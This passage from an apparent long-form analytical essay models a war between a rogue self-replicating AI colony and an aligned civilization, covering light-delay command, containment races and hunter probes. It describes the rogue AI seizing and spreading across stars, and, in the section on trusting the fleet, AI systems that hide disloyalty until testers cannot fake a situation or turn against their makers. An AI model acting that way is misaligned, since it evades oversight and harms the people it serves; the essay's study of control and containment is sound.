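An expedition that occupied the system permanently wouldn't need a perfect search, because any seed it missed would give off heat as it grew. Light from 1,000 AU takes about six days to reach the inner system, and a ship travelling at one-hundredth of the speed of light would cover the distance in 19 months. By then, a seed that doubled every year would have tripled to 1,500 tonnes of machinery, and it would face everything the occupier could send. Wiblin considers it feasible for a defender with good monitoring to stamp out stray replicators. An occupier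 would be in the same position, but with nobody bombarding its telescopes.

*MAD with Aliens* also considers leaving automated sentinels behind to remove survivors as they appear, but says this would make an attack much more complex and resource-intensive. An occupier with most of a star's power would need only a small fraction of it to run the sentinels. But it would have to keep them running for a very long time, since a seed could return after 11,000 years.

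To illustrate the danger of leaving early, the paper uses the example of 5,000 human survivors, who it says could grow to seven billion in a little over 700 years at 1 percent a year. Growth at that rate would take about 1,400 years. A single 500-tonne seed that doubled every year would fill the system again in 49 years.

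## How does the delay of light affect command on each side?

An expedition would have to win a battle, search for hidden seeds and then keep watch for thousands of years, nearly all of it without orders from home. The rogue AI could command its colony from inside the same planetary system. This difference matters more when more changes while a message is travelling, so the table compares each delay with the growth of a colony that doubles every year.

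| Who is talking | Time for a question and answer | Colony's growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on opposite sides of a swarm at Mercury's distance | 13 minutes | almost none |
| The swarm and a machine 50 AU out | 14 hours | 0.1 percent |
| The swarm and a hidden store 1,000 AU out | 12 days | 2 percent |
| The colony and a star 3.6 light years away | 7 years | about 150-fold |
| The colony's star and the pursuers' home | 20 years | a million-fold |

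NASA already works with delays like the shorter ones. Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth in November 2026, so a message and its reply take two days. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) quotes the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, as saying "we can't do anything fast", but engineers have kept the spacecraft running for 49 years.

### What each side can decide centrally

The rogue AI could make all its slow decisions in one place, including where to mine, how much of its resources to devote to defence and when to send ships to other stars. It would have to delegate the fast ones. A projectile might give only minutes of warning, so lasers on different sides of the swarm would have to choose their own targets.

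The pursuers' commanders at home can decide the fleet's purpose, size and departure date, but their influence fades quickly after launch. If a ship travelling at 0.5c sends a question home $s$ years after launch, the question arrives $1.5s$ years after launch, and the answer reaches the ship $3s$ years after launch. In the standard case, the fleet can get an answer before it arrives only if it sends the question within six years and eight months of launch. Commanders can call off the attack until year 40, because a later message would arrive after the ships.

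Home also knows less about the colony than the fleet does. Halfway there, in year 40, the fleet sees the colony as it was in year 35. An order that reaches the fleet then left home in year 35, when home could see the colony only as it was in year 25. If the colony doubles every year, it grew about a thousandfold between years 25 and 35. Decisions about the battle therefore belong with the fleet, even if home has much better strategists.

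Decisions about reinforcements are harder to delegate. If the fleet loses in year 50, home hears in year 60, and a second fleet that leaves at once arrives in year 80. A colony that doubled every year would have filled its system two years before that fleet arrived. To arrive in time, a second fleet would have to leave before home knew whether the first one needed help.

Once the pursuers arrive, their commanders can talk to their ships as quickly as the rogue AI can talk to its machines. The delay in communicating with home then hinders them little in battle, provided that they have full authority to act without consulting home.

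### Attacking on a timetable

Attacks from several stars are more effective if they arrive together. Beams from three well-chosen directions leave a swarm's collectors with no safe angle, but only while all three are shining. Because of the light delay between stars, the attackers can't coordinate the timing by conferring during the attack.

Unreliable messages make this worse, as a standard puzzle in computer science shows. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two generals who win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They have no plan yet, their only messenger might be captured, and neither will attack unless certain that the other will. If one general sends a time for the attack, the other has to confirm it, then the first has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

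No number of messages can guarantee that two generals attack together if any message might be lost. Suppose some plan worked with a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the receiver would have to attack even if it hadn't. The last message was therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message until none are left, and a general would have to attack without ever having been told of a plan.

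The pursuers could get round this by accepting less than certainty. If one message in ten goes astray at random, sending the order three times cuts the risk that none arrives to one in a thousand. They could instead agree on the plan before the forces separate, so that nobody has to send it. Halpern and Moses show that parties whose clocks agree to within some margin can then act within that margin of one another. The clocks on moving ships need correcting, since a 20-year flight at 0.5c takes only 17.3 years on board. Engines would cause more trouble, because an uncorrected speed error of 0.1% on that flight makes a ship about a week early or late.

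A force that starts $d$ light years from its target and travels at a fraction $v$ of light speed must leave in year $T - d/v$ to arrive in year $T$. Suppose that in the late case the home civilization has also settled two other stars, each 8 light years from home, and wants everything to arrive in year 320.

| Distance from the colony | Ships at 0.5c leave | Beams leave | Latest view of the colony before the beam leaves |
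|---|---|---|---|
| 6 light years | year 308 | year 314 | year 308 |
| 10 light years (home) | year 300 | year 310 | year 300 |
| 14 light years | year 292 | year 306 | year 292 |

The ships from the farthest star leave in year 292. If home chooses the date and sends it by radio, it has to do so by year 284, when it sees the colony as it was in year 274. The information behind that choice is therefore 46 years old when the attack arrives, although each force can still adjust its aim.

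Such a timetable is hard to adjust when something unexpected happens. If the rogue AI starts moving its industry outwards in year 300, the nearest attackers see this in year 306 and have eight years to change their plans. People at home see it just as they are due to fire. The attackers at the farthest star see it in year 314, eight years after their beam left. If the nearest force changes its firing date in response, its attack will no longer arrive at the same time as the others.

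The forces could agree in advance how to respond to surprises that all of them will see. For example, they could treat a certain dimming of the colony's star as the signal to attack, and time their beams to arrive 28 years after the dimming. The farthest force would fire as soon as it saw the signal, home would fire eight years after seeing it, and the nearest force would fire sixteen years after seeing it. Nobody would have to send a message, because the star's light would carry the signal to everyone. But the colony could grow enormously in 28 years, and a rogue AI that guessed the rule could dim its star on purpose.

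### Designs that overtake the fleet

Radio and laser signals travel faster than the ships, so a fleet can arrive with better designs than it left with. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) suggest sending newer AI to a probe already at another star, as an extension of today's spacecraft software updates. They also imagine an AI that travels between probes as a signal. An AI that had fought the colony could join another fleet years away without a ship.

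A fleet that travels at speed $v$ to a star $d$ light years away can receive

$$d\left(\frac{1}{v} - 1\right)$$

years of work done at home after its launch. In both cases here that is ten years. At 0.9c it would be only 13 months, so faster fleets get fewer updates.

Sending a 20-terabyte AI to a distant fleet should not be hard. A one-megawatt laser with a one-kilometre aperture would put about a billion photons a second into a 10-square-metre telescope 10 light years away. Even at one bit per photon, the transmission would take less than two days. Forethought's essay on path-dependence describes arriving spacecraft building an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions, and a fleet could do the same.

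These updates can immediately improve the software of a ship in flight, and later whatever it builds after it arrives, but they can't improve its engines or brakes. If both sides can already make anything that known physics allows, the updates won't contain new science. They could still include designs for weapons and factories that were tested at home on a scale the fleet can't match. The colony would have its own industry for such tests, so the updates would do more to help the pursuers catch up than to put them ahead.

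A ship that arrives early could also help the ships behind it. Centauri Dreams describes a story by Baxter in which a probe uses its own fusion engine to stop at Alpha Centauri, then builds a power station whose beam slows later ships. Pursuers who did this at the colony's star could send later ships without braking fuel, if the station survived long enough.

A fleet that accepts software by radio gives the rogue AI another way to attack it. Digital signatures, checked with keys loaded before launch, would stop most forgeries. They would not help if a rogue AI took control of the transmitter at home and its signing keys.

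### Can the fleet be trusted?

The pursuers need AI systems that can fight, mine, build and copy themselves for decades without supervision, and the same abilities made the rogue AI dangerous. In its account of Hein and Baxter's probes, Centauri Dreams discusses whether a self-improving AI might change itself until it endangered its mission or its makers. A commenter there suggested a fail-safe such as a limited lifespan, but that would work poorly for a fleet that may have to deal with hidden seeds returning after thousands of years.

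Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that institutions run by AI could keep the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume that someone has already worked out how to give an AI the intended goals, which an aligned expansion would also require. They call this problem unsolved but probably solvable.

Their argument begins with copying. If a computer stores three copies of each bit and takes the majority, and each copy has a small independent chance $p$ of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is about

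$$P \approx 3p^2$$

Suppose $p$ is one in a million by the end of the flight. A single copy of a 20-terabyte AI would then contain about 160 million wrong bits. Three copies would leave about 480 wrong bits, and five would leave about a 1 in 600 chance of any. Better error-correcting codes give the same protection with less storage. A collision could destroy every copy on a ship, so the fleet would spread the copies over several ships.

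The flight should therefore cause little drift, especially if the fleet keeps most of its AI systems switched off. The danger comes when those systems start to learn. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction protects stored data but doesn't prevent changes that come from processing new information correctly. Learning could change an AI's goals if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, or if they depend on concepts whose meaning shifts as it learns.

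They suggest several remedies:

- Resetting systems often to a version that has passed thorough tests.
- Having less experienced copies supervise the ones that have learned most.
- Starting several fresh copies for an important decision, briefing each differently and comparing their answers.
- Testing systems in simulated crises and inspecting their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

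They conclude that an institution could more likely than not eliminate nearly all unwanted internal drift. The remedies suit a fleet fairly well, because it can carry the original AI and its testers. They would also prefer one central authority to interpret complex goals, since separate interpreters might diverge and come into conflict. But with a 20-year wait for an answer, each fleet would need its own interpreter, and preferably rules agreed beforehand for settling disputes with the others.

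But their most confident claims are about an institution with no serious rivals. It can tolerate slow, wasteful checks and refuse to explore ideas that might change its values. A fleet at war has to learn about its enemy, and the enemy may be choosing what the fleet sees. Checks would also slow the fleet's growth after it landed, just as spending on defence slows the colony's growth. Tests can also miss disloyalty, because a disloyal AI might wait for a situation that its testers could not fake. The suggested answer is extra supervision whenever something unprecedented happens, which in this war might be most of the time.

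Using identical systems throughout the fleet creates a different risk. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every ship sent to another star carry a trusted AI strong enough to enforce a few basic rules there. It acknowledges that one bug could affect every copy, and that using many designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If ten ships share one design, there is a 1 percent chance that all ten fail. Giving each ship its own design makes that outcome extremely unlikely, but raises the chance that at least one ship is flawed to nearly 10 percent.

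A single flawed ship that can copy itself could start a second rogue colony, so the pursuers could tolerate fewer losses than an ordinary navy, which could easily accept losing one ship in ten. They would probably want ships of a few different designs, kept close enough together for the loyal ones to stop a disloyal one within days.

The rogue AI could use the same methods to keep its own copies united. The copies would only have to share its goals, even if no one else would endorse them. It could compare the copies within its star system every few days, and dormant seeds would hardly drift because they learn nothing. The pursuers should not count on the colony splitting into factions, though it might if the AI's goals were selfish. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a human mind could conflict because each would pursue its own happiness, and copies of an AI that valued only its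 own survival could have the same problem. Identical copies would also share any weakness that the pursuers found in one.

### Governing at a distance

Phil Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that no central authority could keep the peace among distant settlements. Settlers on different worlds would become different species with different ideologies, and would struggle to trust one another. Each settlement would arm in self-defence, which would alarm its neighbours. On Earth a government can break this cycle, but Torres compares a cosmic government to police who arrive three weeks after a robbery. One of his examples is a planet 10.5 light years away, almost exactly the distance in this scenario.

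The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres had treated very different distances alike. Delays of years or decades, he wrote, are "comparable to those of ancient empires", especially for beings with long lives. He thought only delays of millennia or more would have at least some of the consequences Torres described. He also expected minds that were no longer biological to lose much of their inherited aggression. Defenders of planetary systems, he thought, would have an overwhelming advantage unless the attacker's technology was far superior.

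Much of Torres's argument doesn't apply to this war. Torres describes many peoples who grow apart and come to fear each other, but the two sides here are enemies from the start, and each can keep its members similar. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) objects that isolated settlements with nothing to compete for should have less reason to fight. That is reasonable for peaceful neighbours, but the rogue AI wants more stars and the pursuers have come to stop it.

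Torres's point about slow police does apply to the pursuers' own fleet. If the fleet turned against its makers in year 50, people at home would find out in year 60, and ships sent to stop it would arrive in year 80. They would face a rogue colony with a 30-year head start, as in the standard case. Putting a trusted AI on every ship would partly solve this problem, because the police would already be there.

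Ćirković's comparison with empires fits the command of a loyal fleet. Governors could run a province with broad instructions and years between letters, and AI commanders with copied goals should be more dependable than most governors. The comparison fits a revolt less well, because no Roman province could grow a thousandfold while the news travelled to Rome. A rebel colony that doubled every year could grow that much in ten years. If it doubled every five years, it would only quadruple in that time, and the comparison would fit much better.

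Ćirković's other two points help less. A rogue AI needs no inherited aggression to fight for its goals, and he accepts that differing goals can cause conflict. He gives no calculation for the defender's advantage he describes, and he makes an exception for attackers with better technology but not for those with greater industry. A young colony is more likely to lack industry than technology.

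## Could the rogue AI's spread be surrounded and contained?

Pursuers who can't remove the colony could still try to contain it. To do that, they would have to reach the surrounding stars before the rogue AI's probes do, or stop the probes in flight or soon after they land.

### Who gets to a star first

Suppose the colony starts launching probes in year $T_r$ and the aligned side starts launching ships from the Sun in year $T_a$. A star lies $d_r$ light years from the colony and $d_a$ from the Sun, and the two sides travel at fractions $v_r$ and $v_a$ of the speed of light. The colony reaches the star first if

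$$T_r + \frac{d_r}{v_r} < T_a + \frac{d_a}{v_a}$$

In the standard case, the colony starts launching in year 25 and the aligned side in year 30, both at 0.5c. The aligned side then reaches a star first only if the star is at least 2.5 light years closer to the Sun than to the colony. The boundary between their regions is one half of a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the Sun and opens away from the colony. At its closest, it is 3.75 light years from the Sun. The surface never closes, so the rogue AI's region has no outer limit.

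Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, derived the same shape for civilizations billions of light years apart, assuming that whoever reaches a place first owns it completely and that both sides end up with the same top speed.

Far from both stars, the share of the sky in which the colony arrives first is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{v\,(T_a - T_r)}{D}\right)$$

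where $v$ is the shared speed and $D$ is the 10 light years between the Sun and the colony. That gives the colony 62.5 percent. Each year's delay in its first launch costs it another 2.5 percent of the sky.

The formula works only when the colony's lead is short. In the late case, the aligned side starts in year 300, 275 years after the colony, and by then the colony's probes have traveled 137.5 light years in every direction. If both sides travel at the same speed, the aligned side doesn't arrive first anywhere. The colony's probes could reach the Sun itself in year 45, so people at home would have to defend their own system long before they sent anyone out.

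Year 25 is about the earliest the colony could launch a new seed. Launching a one-tonne seed at 0.5c takes about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ joules, not counting any fuel for braking. If the whole colony were thin film close to its star and turned a third of the light it caught into launch energy, it would need about 1,000 tonnes of film to collect that much in a year. A one-tonne seed reaches that mass in ten doublings. If the new seed has to carry a fusion rocket for braking, the colony needs about 19 doublings.

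| Colony's doubling time | First launch if braking adds little mass | Colony's share of the distant sky | First launch with fusion brakes | Colony's share of the distant sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | year 25 | 62.5% | year 30 | 50% |
| 1 year | year 30 | 50% | year 39 | about 27% |
| 5 years | year 70 | none | year 117 | none |

A real colony would launch later, since some of its mass would be mines and factories. The slowest colony in the table can't launch anything before the pursuers arrive in year 50.

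### Trying to be faster

If the aligned ships are even slightly faster, the boundary closes into an egg-shaped surface around the colony. Directly beyond the colony, its farthest point is at a distance of

$$x = \frac{v_r\,(T_a - T_r) + kD}{1 - k}, \qquad k = \frac{v_r}{v_a}$$

If the colony launches ships at 0.5c from year 25 and the aligned ships travel at 0.6c, the rogue region reaches about 6 light years towards the Sun and 65 beyond the colony. It would contain roughly 800 stars, and the aligned side would finish enclosing it in year 155. If the aligned ships travel at 0.51c instead, the region reaches over 600 light years beyond the colony and contains several hundred thousand stars. In the late case, even with aligned ships at 0.6c, the region reaches about 875 light years beyond the colony and 775 in the opposite direction, far past the Sun. It contains several million stars, and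 the enclosure isn't complete until year 1775.

A lasting advantage in speed is hard to get because nobody can exceed the speed of light. If the colony's probes fly at 0.9c and the aligned ships at 0.99c, the standard lead gives a region that reaches about 150 light years beyond the colony. If the probes fly at 0.99c and the ships at 0.999c, it reaches about 1,650 light years, because the ratio of their speeds is closer to one.

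Launching a ship at 0.6c also takes about 60 percent more energy per kilogram than launching one at 0.5c, and about nine times as much if the ship brakes with a fusion rocket. The rogue AI could make its probes faster too. If they flew at 0.6c and the aligned ships stayed at 0.5c, the aligned region would be the one surrounded, and it would end 35 light years from the Sun even on the side away from the colony.

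When both sides have faster ships, the side that leaves first gains an advantage. If the aligned side waits until it sees the colony's first launch, the colony gets a ten-year lead. The colony's share of the distant sky is then 75 percent if both sides travel at 0.5c and 95 percent if they travel at 0.9c. Olson found a similar effect for expansion between galaxies. A latecomer benefits from a higher speed limit up to roughly 0.75c, but above that it loses more to its rival's lead than it gains in reach.

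If ships hop from star to star instead of flying directly from home, the time spent at each stop also affects how fast a side spreads. With hops of 10 light years at 0.5c, a side that needs five years at each star to build its next ships advances at 0.4c on average, while one that needs ten years advances at 0.33c. The pursuers need to check the loyalty of their own machines, and the added time at each stop could lose them the race even if their ships are just as fast.

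### Closing in from several sides

The aligned side could enclose the rogue region without faster ships by launching from several stars at once, and four would be enough. Suppose it holds the Sun and three other stars, each 10 light years from the colony and evenly spaced around it like the corners of a pyramid with four triangular faces. If all four launch in year 30 at 0.5c, the rogue region extends about 6 light years toward each of the four stars and 56 light years at its farthest point.

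In Olson's model, two civilizations can be enough to trap a third between them because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel. That limit makes no difference over tens of light years.

The three other stars would be about 16 light years from the Sun, a flight of nearly 33 years. To launch from them in year 30, the aligned side must have sent its settlers about three years before the rogue probe left home, and earlier still to give them time to build. So this kind of containment works only if the aligned expansion is under way before anything goes wrong. It also requires slow ships, because with a five-year lead, four stars are no longer enough once both sides fly faster than about two-thirds of light speed.

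### What more resources can buy

In *Space races*, Sandberg considered two groups that start from the same place at the same time and want the same stars. The richer group wins everything, because it can send equally heavy probes to the same places and give each one more energy. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets and send faster probes there, but the richer group can do the same if it finds out which ones. Secrecy and choosing targets at random therefore help the poorer group.

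This advantage ends once both sides reach the highest speed that dust and radiation allow. More resources then allow more probes but not earlier arrivals, and each launch is a bet that the rival's probe will fail on the way. In the standard case the two sides also start from different places, so a richer home civilization can't make up for the 10 extra light years its probes must travel to reach stars on the far side of the colony unless those probes are faster.

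Sandberg also examined a slower start. One group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and sends a probe directly to a star 200 light years away at 0.83c, which takes 240 years. The other group can reach only 0.55c, so a direct trip would take it over 360 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and then pools their resources for a much faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to spend more than 7 but no more than about 40 years gathering resources.

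The example favors the slow starter. Sandberg assumes that both groups can turn matter freely into energy, which would give them far more energy than a Dyson swarm provides. The 214 years also leave out the time needed to put newly reached resources to use, which Sandberg estimates at about 40 years. Including it would turn a win by 26 years into a loss by 14. A delay like that matters for the stars around the colony because they are so close, though it would hardly matter over millions of light years. Sandberg adds that the direct group makes a major mistake by leaving the nearby stars to its rival, and a rogue AI probably wouldn't do that.

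Waiting for faster ships makes sense only for distant targets. If it takes ten years to raise ship speed from 0.5c to 0.6c, the faster ships will arrive sooner only at stars more than 30 light years away. The aligned side could send slow ships to nearby stars immediately and fast ships to distant ones later.

### Holding the stars around the colony

The aligned side would have the defender's advantage at any star it reached first, because the rogue AI would have to bring an army across several light years to attack it.

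The nearest neighbouring star would typically be about 3.6 light years from the colony. If that star is on the side towards the Sun, aligned ships that leave home in year 30 reach it first only if the colony launches nothing towards it before about year 36. If it is on the far side, they reach it first only if the colony launches nothing towards it before year 50. A colony that doubles every year and has to use fusion brakes would probably be first to a neighbour on the far side but not to one on the side towards the Sun.

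Most nearby stars are dim, so a neighbouring star would be hard to hold. Suppose the aligned side has built a full swarm around a star with a hundredth of the Sun's output and uses all of its power for defence. If an attacker needs 5 or 20 times the defender's power, the two ratios used earlier, a saturated colony around a Sun-like star could overwhelm that swarm with only 5 or 20 percent of its own power. A typical star in this part of the galaxy has about 15 others within 10 light years. If all of them were equally dim and defended in the same way, the colony could attack all 15 at once at the lower ratio, but only five at the higher one. The aligned side would need a few bright stars, or help from home that left years before the attack.

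Even if the surrounding ring of stars held, the rogue AI's probes could still fly between those stars and settle beyond them.

### A probe for every star

In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other reachable galaxy. The estimate holds up for light probes, but the energy needed depends heavily on the seed's mass and how it brakes. The table shows how long a full Dyson swarm around the Sun would take to launch one seed at 0.5c to each of 100 billion stars, ignoring losses.

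| Mass of each seed | If braking adds little mass | With fusion brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | a tenth of a second | about a minute |
| 1 tonne | an hour | 4 weeks |
| 500 tonnes | 3 weeks | 39 years |

A colony that doubled every six months would finish its swarm in year 49. Even if it turned only a third of the light it collected into launch energy, it could launch a one-tonne seed with fusion brakes toward every star in the galaxy within about three months. The pursuers would arrive in year 50, after the probes had left.

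A colony that doubled once a year would be far more limited. If it used all its power, it could launch about one such seed every six hours by year 50, and about a thousand in total over the preceding year. Those launches would compete with growth and defence for power.

The lightest seeds might not survive the trip. Lacki (2021), in *Galactic Traversability*, assumes small, fast craft have no protection from gas and dust, since shielding would weigh too much. A grain of dust hits such a craft hard enough to leave a crater. The rogue AI could make up for moderate losses by sending more seeds, so the aligned side shouldn't count on dust to stop the spread.

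With so many launches, something would probably get through, just as searchers would probably miss at least one of many hidden seeds.

But containment can still succeed after one probe escapes. Suppose the probe leaves the colony in year 45 at 0.5c, and the aligned side has been sending its own ships to every star since year 30. The probe can arrive first only at stars in about an eighth of the distant sky, roughly away from the Sun, and its head start there is at most five years, however far it flies. By the earlier formula, a 1,000-tonne expedition would win if the new colony took more than about five months to double. If the probe left in year 25, its longest head start would be 25 years, and the new colony would have to take more than 1.9 years to double for the expedition to win.

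This plan needs an expedition to every star the probe might have chosen. Roughly 15 million stars lie within 1,000 light years, if they are as common everywhere as they are near the Sun. A full Dyson swarm around the Sun would need about four days to launch 1,000 tonnes with fusion brakes to each of them. In the earlier growth example, home doesn't have its full swarm until year 38, and waiting until then adds eight years to every head start.

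### Catching probes in flight

A ship with the same top speed can't overtake a probe from behind, but a guard post ahead of the probe can send something into its path. Suppose guard posts surround the colony at a distance $R$. Light from a launch reaches a post after $R$ years, and a probe at speed $v$ crosses the ring after $R/v$ years. In the time between, an interceptor at speed $u$ can move sideways by

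$$R\,u\left(\frac{1}{v} - 1\right)$$

A wider ring has more area to cover, but it also gives more warning, and the two effects cancel out. Ignoring overlaps, the number of posts needed is

$$N \approx \frac{4}{u^2\left(\frac{1}{v} - 1\right)^2}$$

whatever the size of the ring. Against probes at 0.5c, interceptors that fly at 0.1c need about 400 posts, while interceptors at 0.5c need only 16. That is close to the number of stars within 10 light years of the colony, though real stars aren't evenly spaced. Against probes at 0.9c, the numbers rise to about 32,000 and 1,300.

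The guards have a large energy advantage because their interceptors don't have to stop. Launching a one-tonne interceptor at 0.5c takes 1/670 as much energy as launching a one-tonne seed that carries fusion brakes. Even an interceptor of a few grams could wreck a probe at these speeds.

The posts would have difficulty finding the target. The launch would be bright, but the rogue AI could use its star to hide it from some of the posts, and the probe could change course slightly once its engine or launching beam was off. By Sandberg's heating formula, interstellar gas would warm a one-metre cube travelling at 0.5c to about room temperature, and the cube would radiate around 2.4 kilowatts. At 1,000 AU, a telescope with an area of one square kilometre would receive less than one photon a second from the cube. The gas around the Sun is thinner than the formula assumes, so a probe there would be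 even fainter.

A small ring of posts around the colony makes a probe easier to find, because the probe has less time to stray from its predicted path. But the colony's weapons can easily reach those posts, and the colony can attack them shortly before it launches the probe. Posts at neighbouring stars are safer, but a probe that has travelled several light years could be a few AU from its predicted position.

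### Hunters that breed

The aligned side could release self-replicating machines to hunt the rogue AI's probes instead of guarding every route. The nearest published work comes from a debate about aliens. Some researchers suggested that nobody has seen alien probes because copying errors turned some of them into predators, which ate the rest.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. For $R$ prey and $P$ predators at one star, and ignoring travel,

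$$\frac{dR}{dt} = b_R R\left(1 - \frac{R}{K}\right) - d_R R P, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = b_P P R - d_P P$$

Here $b_R$ is the rate at which prey multiply, $K$ is the number of prey the system can support, and $d_R$ is the rate at which predators kill them. Predators multiply at the rate $b_P$ by eating prey and die at the rate $d_P$. Forgan applied these equations to each of 500 stars, linked neighbouring stars in a network, and let both kinds of probe travel along the links.

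Prey survived in large numbers throughout. In some runs the two populations stabilized, and in others they kept rising and falling, depending on how growth rates, resources and travel varied between stars. The predators can't eliminate the prey because they starve when the number of prey, $R$, falls below $d_P/b_P$, the level at which the predator population holds steady. With the values Forgan used for a single star, the prey settle at 1,000 probes where the system could support 20,000. That is a 95 percent reduction, but 1,000 seeds would still be a disaster for the aligned side.

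Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that a predatory probe would probably still be able to mine asteroids. They gave the predators a second source of growth, at a rate $A$. In Forgan's notation, the second equation becomes

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \left(b_P R - d_P + A\right) P$$

If $A$ is greater than $d_P$, the predators multiply even without prey. They eventually become numerous enough to kill prey faster than the prey can breed, and the prey die out. The predators then spread across the galaxy instead, about as fast as the original probes would have.

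The aligned side faces a dilemma. Hunters that can get raw material only from the rogue AI's machines can't overrun the galaxy, but they also leave survivors. Letting them use other raw material would allow them to destroy the survivors, but the aligned side would then have to trust them with everything they settle afterwards. Chen and colleagues advise designers of exploration probes to keep the ability to find raw material separate from the ability to recognise other probes as their own, because a single error might otherwise change both. This advice would also suit hunters, which must never mistake friendly machines for targets.

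Both models are very unlike a war. The prey don't hide or plan, and in Chen and colleagues' model every predator can reach every prey. Forgan measures rates per million years, and in one run with little travel the populations took 200 to 400 million years to stabilize. The results are better evidence on whether hunters need their own supplies than on how long a hunt would take.

The hunters' position matters as well as their number. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley describes a "predator shadow", a region that ordinary probes never reach because predators block the way. Hunters on one side of the colony could protect the stars behind them in the same way.

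Wiley also shows how such a barrier can fail. In a model by Landis, each new settlement either keeps expanding or stops for good, and the ones that stop can form a shell that traps the rest. Wiley added a small chance that a settlement would die or change its mind. Even when settlements rarely changed their minds, the trapped ones eventually got out and reached every star. A failed guard post would open the same kind of gap, though, unlike in the model, a loyal neighbour could replace it.

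Lacki also points out that the stars' random motions break up barriers of this kind. At a typical 30 kilometres per second, a star takes about 10,000 years to move one light year. A ring around the colony could therefore last for thousands of years without much change, but the aligned side would have to maintain it indefinitely.

### Could one escape end everything?

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that self-replicating machines could destroy a galactic civilization. Stone is certain that such machines are possible and gives a 75 percent chance that they would end such a civilization if someone released them. A larger civilization has more places to survive, but also more independent groups that could make the mistake of releasing the machines. If, for example, each of a million star systems had a one-in-a-million chance per century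 of releasing them, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did so in the first century.

The argument relies on attack being stronger than defence, which Stone admits is a minority view. Stone accepts that one system's replicators might not be a threat if star systems favour the defender, but doubts that they do, because a replicating probe could study any defence and redesign itself to beat it.

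Defenders can redesign their weapons too, and they have a whole star's industry to build them with. Stone also expects that there will always be a more powerful weapon, which may be true if some physics is still undiscovered. But if both sides already know how to build everything that known physics allows, a newly landed seed can't invent a weapon that would get it past a Dyson swarm.

One commenter replied that a civilization able to settle the stars would almost certainly have created superintelligence first, so aligned machines would already control the matter an attacker would need. The commenter added that outside attackers would have no better technology than the defenders, and that backups elsewhere could restore whatever they destroyed. Stone answered that the first interstellar mission might leave before superintelligence existed. Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum's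 copy of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, also thought a civilization could defend itself against replicating probes.

The replies are convincing for stars the aligned side already occupies, where it could deal with a newly landed seed as it would with a hidden one. They don't help at empty stars, where the rogue AI's probes could grow for decades with nobody to stop them. In the scenario Stone quotes from the novelist Charlie Stross, probes watch for young technological civilizations and destroy them before they can defend themselves. The aligned side would be in a similar position if it stayed at home until the rogue AI's probes had filled the stars around it.

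Stone suggests that later, faster ships could catch up with an early mission and bring its settlers under a common government. That depends on the first settlers being slow and in no hurry to move on. A rogue AI that wanted more stars would send its next probes as soon as it could, and the aligned side would have to reach each landing site while the colony there was still small.

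## If an attack cost more than it gained, what would the two sides do?

Even pursuers who could take the colony's star might have better uses for their ships. Millidge argues that war between mature galaxies isn't worthwhile, because the attacker would probably use up more resources than it could gain by settling what was left. He thinks even a "paperclipper", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, would not invade its neighbours, since doing so would leave it with fewer paperclips overall.

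He allows exceptions if the attacker wants the other side gone as an end in itself, or if the defender is still young enough to destroy with few resources.

### Does conquest pay between neighbouring stars?

Whether an attack would use more energy than it gained depends heavily on how long the war lasts. A star of the Sun's age has about 5 billion years of steady light left. A coalition that put the whole output of 20 such stars into a war could fight for 250 million years before using more energy than the captured star would provide. Millidge expects wars between galaxies to last millions and perhaps billions of years. A war across only 10 light years would probably end far sooner if the attackers could win it.

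The star would be worth less to impatient attackers. If they value each year's output 1 percent less than the previous year's, the star's whole future is worth only about 100 years of its output to them. An attack that used all the output of 20 similar stars would use up that much in five years.

Settling an empty star also takes less energy than capturing an occupied one. Against a colony that doubles every year, the pursuers need about 100 million tonnes of ships to match its weapons in year 50. The energy needed to launch those ships could instead send 500-tonne seeds to 200,000 stars. While empty stars remain within reach, the colony's resources alone are a poor reason to fight.

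### When an attack is worth it

A simple rule is that the pursuers should attack if

$$P\,(S + F + H) > C$$

where $P$ is the chance of success and $C$ is the cost. The value of success has three parts: the system itself ($S$), the further stars denied to the rogue AI ($F$) and any harm ended ($H$). The table applies the rule to a colony that doubles every year, and assumes that in the late case the home civilization settles no other stars before year 300.

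| | Attack arrives in year 50 | Attack arrives in year 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, $P$ | good, if the fleet is large enough | close to zero |
| System gained, $S$ | one | one |
| Further stars denied, $F$ | few or very many, depending on where else aligned ships have gone | few, because the rogue AI may already hold 40,000 |
| Harm ended, $H$ | nearly everything the colony would have gone on to do | the harm at one system |
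| Cost, $C$ | weeks of a young industry's output | more than 5 to 20 Sun-like stars' full output while the fight lasts |

The 40,000 is roughly the number of stars within 140 light years, which is how far the colony's probes could have travelled by year 320 if the first left in year 39.

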